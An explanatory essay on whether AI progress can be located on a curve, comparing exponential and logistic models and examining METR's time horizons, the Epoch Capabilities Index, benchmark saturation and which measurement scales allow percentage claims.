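# Can AI progress be placed on a scale from zero to full potential?

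## What a claim about AI's position on a curve must specify

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its progress by placing it on a curve. Some say it is near the end of an exponential, in which a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal period. Others say it is past the midpoint of an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Still others give a percentage of the way to general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any mental work that a person can do. These are all claims about position, meaning where a system stands between a starting point and an endpoint. Most of them concern capability, or what an AI system can do when asked.

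Two claims from early 2026 both put AI late on its curve but mean nearly opposite things. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the end of the exponential was close, meaning that AI would soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated AI's inflection point, where an S-curve stops steepening, to 6 June 2025 and concluded that capabilities might plateau soon. A reader told only that AI is "far along" can't tell which of these futures to expect.

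### The five parts

A claim about AI's position on a curve must specify a quantity, a zero point, a unit, an endpoint and a date. Ge and colleagues specify all five, so their claim is a useful example whether or not it is right.

The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At 50% success, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes on a particular suite of software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The horizon depends heavily on the tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80%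 success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A claim about AI's time horizon must therefore specify both the tasks and the success rate.

A time horizon has an obvious zero of no minutes, but a test score often has no obvious zero. Suppose a system gets 60% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25% and the endpoint is 95%. The system has come 63% of the way to the endpoint if zero is a score of 0%, but only 50% if zero is the score from guessing.

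The halfway point also depends on the units. Halfway from 1 to 100 minutes is 50.5 minutes if one counts minutes, and 10 minutes if one counts doublings.

Ge and colleagues estimate an endpoint by fitting the curve h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2) to METR's results. Here h is a model's horizon, d is its release date, σ is a standard S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the δs set the curve's steepness and timing. The endpoint is γ, the height at which the curve flattens. Nobody has observed γ. The fit estimates both γ and the inflection date, so the date is only as reliable as the estimate of γ. Ge and colleagues concede that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

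Finally, a claim must specify its date. The newest model in their data is GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, while METR kept adding models to its chart until Claude Mythos in May 2026. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, enough to make a correct statement about position badly wrong.

In December, ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. The remark includes dates but nothing else from the list. Altman could have meant test scores, sales, the number of mathematical problems solved, or his own sense of surprise, so nobody could check his prediction at the end of 2027. He was speaking on a conference stage, though, and perhaps nobody should hold such a remark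 to a higher standard.

### Three things called potential

Of the five parts, people most often leave out the endpoint. The word "potential", which has at least three meanings in this debate, tends to hide the omission.

"Full potential" can mean the most that any AI system could ever do. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, admits that we don't know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go. The writer Kevin Kelly raised the same doubt twenty years ago in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, when he wrote that it may or may not be possible to expand intelligence without limit from its present level. A percentage of full potential in this sense has an unknown denominator.

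In business the word usually refers, more modestly, to how much of AI's existing ability people are using. In CommBank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), Altman says that the technology has reached "a notable place" while adoption by companies is "still very early". In Estrada's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (2026), Friar describes a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value that companies are capturing. Amodei likewise treats AI's capability and its spread through the economy as two separate exponentials, with the spread lagging behind.

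People disagree about how clearly AI's use can be separated from its capability. Patel argued to Amodei that people blame slow adoption when a model can't do a job. He said that adopting AI should be easier than hiring people, because an AI system can read a firm's whole message archive in minutes and a firm can copy an AI worker that performs well. Yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei answered that large enterprises adopt his company's coding tool many months later than start-ups do, even though it takes almost no effort to set up. Both can be partly right, but if Patel is even partly right, some of the low use that people attribute to slow adoption occurs because models can't do the work.

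The remaining sense is how much further the inputs (chips, data, electricity and money) can grow. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing capacity has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about ten doublings in a little over four years. This was partly because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text already existed in digital form. According to the same article, some of these advantages are likely to fade.

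The three amounts can change separately. Computing capacity could grow another thousandfold while capability barely rose, if each extra chip added less and less. The share of firms using AI could rise from 10% to 90% without a new model. The claim that AI has reached "only a few percent of its potential" could refer to any of the three, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others.

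### An exponential has no middle

Exponential growth follows the formula

x(t) = x0·e^(rt)

where x0 is the value at time zero, r is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or 0.693 / r. A quantity that doubles every 4 months has r = 0.173 per month and grows eightfold in a year.

If the starting point moves forward by s months, the formula gives x(t + s) = e^(rs)·x(t), which is the old curve multiplied by a constant. From either starting point, the curve doubles with every doubling time going forward and halves with every doubling time going back. The formula doesn't distinguish any point on the curve from any other, so the curve has no early, middle or late part.

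Many people nevertheless think they can see a "knee" where slow growth turns explosive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in his book *The Singularity Is Near* that many technologies were approaching theirs. Modis (2012) replied in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that exponentials don't have knees. On a linear graph with today's value at the top, an exponential curve was at half the height of the page one doubling ago, 6% four doublings ago, and below 1% seven doublings ago, where it is hard to tell from the axis. The bend therefore always appears within the last few doublings. If the graph is redrawn in two years with the new value at the top, the bend will appear two years further to the right.

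On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount, the same exponential becomes a straight line. The University of Maryland's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* (2007) warns that this works only when the growth factor is constant. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 rise more and more steeply on an ordinary axis, but their successive growth factors are 4, 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44, so their curve flattens on a logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis is therefore a quick test of whether something is growing exponentially, but it doesn't show how far along that thing is.

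Kelly argued that someone who drew Kurzweil's graph of accelerating progress in 1800 would have found the explosion due in 1800. Altman likewise writes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that it is one smooth curve. Yet he opens the same essay by saying that the takeoff has started. If the curve is as smooth as he describes, he needs something other than the curve to date the start of the takeoff.

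A horizon of eight hours matters because people work in days, and a system that reaches it may be able to take over a day's assignment. That threshold comes from the length of the working day, and a different job would have a different threshold. Anyone who calls AI "near the end of the exponential" has to mean either that it is close to a level set by something other than the curve or that the growth is about to stop. Both claims need an endpoint that the exponential can't provide.

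### A ceiling gives a position

The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. Modis derives it from a simple rule: the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rabbits on a fenced field are the textbook case. Few rabbits means few births, and a full field means no grass for more. The formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where K is the ceiling, the value at which growth levels off, and t0 is the date of the midpoint. At t0 the quantity equals K/2, and there the curve is at its steepest. This is the inflection point. Long before t0 the formula reduces to K·e^(r(t − t0)), a plain exponential.

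Given a ceiling K, AI's position is the fraction of that ceiling it has reached, p = x/K, where x is its current level. Without K, x could be a thousandth of the ceiling or nine-tenths of it.

Modis tries to preserve the idea of a knee by defining it as the moment when an S-curve has fallen visibly behind the exponential it initially followed. The gap between the two, as a share of the S-curve's own level, is p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached. The gap is 11% when the quantity has reached 10% of its ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% at the midpoint. Modis considers a 15% gap clear enough for most people to see. This definition is reasonable, but it depends on the ceiling, K, so one can locate the knee only after finding K, which early data seldom allow.

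The logistic formula, rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − t0), also converts position into time. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling that currently doubles every 4 months would need a hundredfold increase to reach the ceiling. If growth stayed exponential, that would take 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months.

On a logistic curve, the present growth rate is r(1 − p). Here p is 1%, so r = 0.173 / 0.99 = 0.175 per month. The midpoint is ln 99 / 0.175 months away, or about 26 months. The curve is symmetrical, so the climb from 50% to 99% takes about another 26 months, and the quantity reaches 99% after about 52 months.

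| Months from now | Exponential, % of ceiling | Logistic, % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 32 | 25 |
| 24 | 64 | 40 |
| 28 | 128 | 58 |
| 36 | 512 | 85 |
| 52 | 8,192 | 99 |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first year, so a forecaster who chose the wrong one would be off by very little. By the end of the third year, they differ by a factor of six.

### Why one percent can be late

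A position of 1% may not be near the beginning, because a process can be at 1% of its final volume when most of its time has passed. Bartlett's 1978 physics article, *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, gives the classic example. Someone puts one bacterium in a bottle at 11:00, the bacteria double every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is therefore half full at 11:59 and 3% full at 11:55. It passes 1% at about 11:53, when almost nine-tenths of the hour has gone.

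Bartlett's second illustration came from a reader's letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, which said that population growth in the valley was no problem because there was 15 times as much open space as developed land. That makes the valley one-sixteenth full, as the bacteria's bottle is at four minutes to noon. Adding space doesn't help much either. If the bacteria discover three more bottles at 11:59, their total space quadruples, but they fill all of it by 12:02.

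Errors in estimating the ceiling K lead to fairly small errors in time, as long as the doubling time holds and the estimate is wrong by a factor of, say, ten rather than a million. If the ceiling in the worked example is really ten times higher, the quantity stands at 0.1% of it instead of 1%, and its midpoint is about 40 months away instead of 26.

Bartlett could name the minute because he had fixed the bottle's size before the story began. In *The AI Bottle*, Toback applies the picture to AI and supposes that AI may now be at five minutes to twelve, but he never gives the bottle a size. He also changes what fills it, from the computing used in training to "Super Intelligence" to the displacement of human work. The urgency that 11:55 expresses may be justified, but the arithmetic doesn't support it without a fixed size and consistent contents.

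Anyone evaluating a claim about AI's position on a curve should first identify the quantity being measured, then check whether its units allow percentages and multiples, and then decide whether the endpoint is human level or above it. These steps should come before estimating a ceiling from the data and asking what drives the growth and how long that can last. Finally, they should word the claim so that later results could prove it wrong.

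## Choosing the quantity to measure

Most numerical claims about AI's position are based on one of three measures: a percentage score on a test, METR's time horizon, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many tests. The choice matters because during 2026 the best models nearly reached a full score on one famously hard test and exceeded the range in which the time horizon is reliable, while their ECI scores rose at close to the usual pace.

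### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems whose answers can be marked right or wrong, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score cannot exceed 100%, but the ability that the benchmark samples may keep growing after a model reaches that limit.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to tell them apart. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the tier with a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Still, the 5% score didn't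 mean that AI was 5% of the way to research mathematics, because mathematicians still have open problems even though AI can now solve nearly the whole tier.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve in full, rose even faster. The best model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. On 3 September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Reports of a benchmark percentage should therefore state the harness as well as the date.

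People are tempted to call improvement exponential when they see rising scores like these. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *The Shape of the Thing*, plotted results on four tests (science questions, professional tasks, a very hard academic exam and logic puzzles) and read all four as exponential, "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test". A blog post in reply, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, takes the fitted curves literally. On GDPval, where industry experts compare AI's work with that of experienced professionals, Mollick's curve doubles every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026. It would pass 100% around 21 April and reach an impossible 110% by summer. On the science questions, the fitted curve is above the scores of all eight of the latest models. Mollick had conceded on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement, but the essay leaves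 that out.

The reply is right about the curves, but they aren't evidence that AI itself is slowing. Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit every six months, and that its score is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped function from the previous section. A model that starts three units below the test's difficulty will score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% at successive half-years. The gains grow from 7 points to 23 and then shrink back to 7, although ability rises steadily. Someone who sees only the scores will report an acceleration and then a plateau, both produced by the test.

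Scores can also rise because people spend more. According to the same reply, the leading entry on the logic puzzles cost $8.08 per attempt, while an older model at a medium setting cost $0.28, so part of the improvement in such a graph may come from higher spending.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. Unlike a percentage score, the horizon has no built-in maximum, because tasks can be any length. It measures how long tasks take humans, so a model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to do the work.

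The construction begins with people. METR timed experts on a collection of tasks, which in the original study numbered 170: 66 short software jobs, a varied set covering cybersecurity, machine learning, programming and general reasoning, and some research-engineering problems of about eight hours each. It then ran the models on the same tasks and recorded which ones they completed. For each model, as Ge and colleagues set out the method, METR fits

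p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β governs how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is 50%. To read off the 80% horizon, one needs the t at which σ gives 0.8. That happens when β(log h − log t) = ln 4, or 1.386, using natural logarithms.

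The two readings can be far apart, as they are for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a β of about 0.58, and with that value the formula gives a task length for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
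|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min (METR) |
| 80% | 27 min (METR) |
| 90% | about 7 min (from the formula) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (from the formula) |

One unexpected failure on an easy task would change the bottom row drastically, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But the table gives some support to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%.

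People usually quote the 50% series. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the values below, and METR added the last one in May.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 h |

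To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and Ge and colleagues report that the line accounted for 98% of the variation. In its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 and 17 respectively. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, which multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, though the institute's figure is for the 80% horizon. A doubling time is therefore of little use without its period and success rate.

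In March 2026 METR also corrected its calculation, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress.

The shortage of long tasks is a much bigger problem. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for that model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." If we take GPT-5's 3 hours as exact, Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, six months later, implies a doubling time of three months. The low end of the interval implies eight months, and the high end about six weeks. So the interval allows growth slower than the trend since 2019 and growth faster than any estimate above.

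METR had already tried to help by enlarging the suite. Its January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This was soon not enough, and METR now regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable. It said that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust. Adding longer tasks is slow, because timing one person on a month-long task takes a month. METR's latest capability update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

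Even a precise horizon would describe only a particular kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a newcomer, such as a freelancer with little knowledge of the project, could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves differed, and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

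Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, because the tasks are too artificial and the people METR timed were too few and too similar to its staff. METR itself lists ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer marks every answer, no other agents get in the way, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. These objections affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If real tasks were harder than METR's by some constant factor, every horizon would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend fails only if AI is improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy work, and METR's suite contains too little messy work to settle that.

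METR has since tried measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would produce the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure includes computing costs and counts partial improvements, so it avoids the pass-or-fail marking that Witkin dislikes. So far it covers one contest, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

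### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of timing people, Epoch AI infers the difficulty of tests from how models score on them. The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Nobody observes C, D or α directly. A fitting procedure adjusts all of them together until the formula reproduces the table of known scores as closely as possible.

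If α is 0.1, a model with C = 150 would score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 12% on one of difficulty 170. A model with C = 164 would score 92% and 35%. An old model may have been tested only on the easier benchmark and a new one only on the harder benchmark. If some other models have been tested on both, the fit can still place the two benchmarks, and so the two models, on one scale. The index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as someone keeps writing harder ones.

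METR's formula has the same form, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' results. Because the formulas have the same form, a steady rise in the ECI should accompany exponential growth in the time horizon. At 14 ECI points a year and a horizon doubling every four months, each doubling corresponds to about five points.

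GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 to 15 points a year, depending on the period. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report by the technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

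The ECI is steadier than the time horizon because it doesn't depend on a single suite of tasks. Claude Mythos caused a panic when it reached the top of METR's chart, but Marcus pointed out that it was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. The difference could mean that Mythos was unusually good at software or that METR's estimate was noisy, and the two measures alone can't separate these explanations.

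Saturation still affects the ECI, though less visibly than it affects a single test. On a test of 43 problems, the formula treats the step from 41 correct answers to 42 as nearly eight times as large as the step from 21 to 22. When the best models are near the top of most benchmarks, a few unusually hard or faulty questions can disproportionately affect their ECI scores. The ECI also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the faster progress it finds is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models on them directly. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

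The index also doesn't translate into anything a person could picture, so a score of 167 has meaning only in comparison with other scores. It is also debatable whether five points represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this problem applies to all measures of AI capability.

### Comparing the measures with real work

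All three measures rely mostly on tasks prepared for testing. Naam's comparison with companies' internal work paired estimates model by model and gave the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also gives the 80% horizon that the ECI would imply for the best models of 1 September 2026, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes).

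A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is well beyond anything METR vouches for even at 50%, so much of the larger gap may come from the extrapolation. A more cautious comparison starts with a published value, the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Doubling every four months, that horizon would have reached about three hours by October 2026. This is still about fifteen times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's criticism holds, though the gap is smaller.

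The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a report on the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the main results, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough estimates from those results, made by assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups and fitting METR's formula to both success rates.

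| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% figure for October is close to Naam's. Surprisingly, the horizon at 50% success doubled in about five months, in line with METR's trends, while at 80% it hardly changed. The same agents in the same company therefore seem to have improved quickly or hardly at all over the seven months, depending on the success rate chosen.

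The 50% row is more reliable because it is close to the task lengths OpenAI reported on. The 80% row extrapolates to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the formula would put the 80% horizon at 36 minutes, so a slightly worse result would have more than doubled the estimate. Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high success rate, and would do better to measure it directly on short tasks like those they plan to delegate.

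Naam's critics have also suggested that some of the work is impossible, since real assignments include badly specified requests and experiments that could never run. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, excluding them would raise October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 by the same calculation, which is a substantial correction but far less than a factor of 33.

OpenAI's tasks also changed as the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports the company's caution that part of the gain may reflect what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have begun handing over harder ones, which would hide some of it. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed suite of tasks.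 It also timed its human experts, whereas OpenAI's task lengths are estimates.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of assignments to launch one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The same agents would have a much longer measured horizon at a company that mostly needed monitoring.

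Even so, in an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That fits the 50% row better than the 80% row. An agent that fails half the time at a three-hour job is still well worth running if a researcher can spot the failures in five minutes, but not if mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

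Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may simply be ahead of the two companies in the comparison. The evidence for this concerns the speed of research rather than the length of tasks. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an assessment for which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is based partly on ECI scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released, and would be lower with public models alone. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although some components are becoming automated. Each finding could be true of the company it describes.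 Outsiders can't check METR's finding because, as Naam complains, Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence.

Asking the people who use AI is not a reliable substitute. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, described in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they were about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated that the tools actually made developers about 20% faster. Such trials are becoming harder to run, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so timing one task no longer captures how much work gets done.

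## Checking whether the units support percentages and multiples

Percentages and multiples make sense only on some scales. A time horizon of 12 hours is twice as long as one of 6 hours, but a model that gets 60% in a mathematics exam isn't twice as good at mathematics as one that gets 30%, and it is hard to say what an ECI twice as high as GPT-5's would mean. Anyone who wants to place AI "10% of the way" to an endpoint has to check the scale first.

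### What each type of scale permits

The usual classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a psychologist, was replying to a British committee that had argued for years about whether anyone could measure human sensation. He thought its members disagreed about the word "measurement", which covers several different things. He distinguished these by asking how people could change the numbers on a scale and still use it for the same purpose.

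On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so one could square every number and lose nothing. An interval scale also has equal steps. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which keeps equal steps equal but changes the ratios: 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so the only permissible change is to multiply by a constant, as when converting feet to inches. (Stevens's fourth type, the nominal scale, covers numbers that are only labels, like those on football shirts.)

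| Scale | Permissible change | Example | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | anything that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | "better" |
| Interval | multiply by a constant, add a constant | degrees Celsius | also "a bigger step" and "10% of the way from A to B" |
| Ratio | multiply by a constant | length, periods of time | also "twice as good" and "10% of the maximum" |

An interval scale is enough to say what percentage of the way something is between two named points. For example, 20°C is 20% of the way from water's freezing point to its boiling point, and so is 68°F. The claim "AI has reached 10% of its full potential" needs a ratio scale because the percentage is measured from zero. "AI is improving exponentially" also needs one because a constant growth factor is a ratio.

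Stevens considered intelligence an ordinal quantity that testers try to bring close to an interval scale, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. He reasoned that people's differences in intelligence are small compared with the amount they all have, much as everyday temperatures vary little compared with their distance from absolute zero. A scale that measures AI progress from zero does need that point defined. A 1959 version of his table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal and standardised scores as interval with a question mark.

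If an equally good choice of units turns "7% of the way" into "71% of the way", the percentage is uninformative, whether or not one accepts Stevens's scheme. The dispute over the scheme is about which calculations are useful. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticize designers of statistical software for relying on it while ignoring old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that people often get fruitful results from averaging ordinal data, which his rules forbid.

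Under this scheme, benchmark scores support very few claims about skill. The number of correct answers is on a ratio scale as a count, but it is at best an ordinal measure of skill. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains why using FrontierMath, whose main set then had 300 problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The score is the same whether the model has become much better at mathematics or has learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. The essay therefore rejects using such scores to claim a "fraction of the way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

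Even the order of two models can depend on how the tiers are weighted. The same essay describes two Google models of late 2025, one solving roughly 40% of the easier tiers and 20% of the hardest, the other roughly 60% and 5%. The second model scores higher, 32.5% to 30%, if the two groups count equally, but the first scores higher, 27% to 23%, if the hardest tier counts double. Mathematics doesn't determine how much the hardest tier should count.

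### One model at 7%, 71% and 80%

The time horizon looks much safer, because durations are on a ratio scale. METR and others have often used a work-month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, as a threshold. If that is the endpoint, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, is about 7% of it.

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis, though, on which equal distances are equal numbers of doublings. Someone who puts a ruler against that axis, with its zero at one minute, will get

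ln 719 / ln 10,020 = 6.58 / 9.21 = 71%

and someone whose axis starts at one second will get

ln 43,140 / ln 601,200 = 10.67 / 13.31 = 80%

since the two times are 43,140 and 601,200 seconds. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a logarithmic axis has to start somewhere else, and the choice of starting point changes the answer. An axis that starts at one hour gives 49%, and one that starts at a thousandth of a second gives 87%.

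The choice of scale matters even more than the wide confidence interval around METR's estimate, which runs from 5 to 66 hours.

| Scale | Position of Claude Opus 4.6 | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, from zero | 7% | 3–40% |
| Doublings, from one minute | 71% | 62–90% |
| Doublings, from one second | 80% | 74–93% |

The range in the first row doesn't overlap with either of the others. Better measurement would narrow all three ranges without bringing them together.

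More data on horizons wouldn't help choose among the three scales either. If the next model had a horizon of 24 hours, it would stand at 14%, 79% or 85%, and each figure would be consistent with its own scale. The scales also give the same forecasts. The current model is 3.8 doublings short of a work-month, which would take about 15 months at one doubling every four months, whether the remaining distance is described as 93%, 29% or 20%.

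A person might still have a good reason to prefer minutes or doublings. If a customer pays for AI work by the hour, a 12-hour task is worth 7% of a month's pay, and minutes are the natural unit. If someone wants to know how much of the wait is over, doublings are better, because at a constant doubling time the share of doublings completed equals the share of time elapsed. Both reasons come from how the number is used, not from METR's results.

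### The argument that capability has no good axis

Gregory Lewis extends this problem to every common measure of AI in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. He argues that the nearly straight line of the ECI and the steep exponential of METR's horizons show the same progress on different vertical axes. On METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A chart of METR's raw scores would therefore look like steady improvement, while the usual chart of hours looks like an explosion.

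Lewis divides measurement into two steps. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, such as from an exam mark to skill at answering exam questions. The second goes from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Decent connections at both steps are enough to support a claim about order, but a claim about size requires both connections to be almost exact. A stopwatch measures a footballer's sprinting speed on a ratio scale, but nobody thinks that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football. The second step is short for sprinters, because running fast is nearly all there is to being a good sprinter.

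ECI scores don't support percentages or multiples because the index's zero and unit are arbitrary. In Epoch's method, adding the same amount to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is 11% higher than GPT-5's, but it would be 34% higher if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-6 Astra is.

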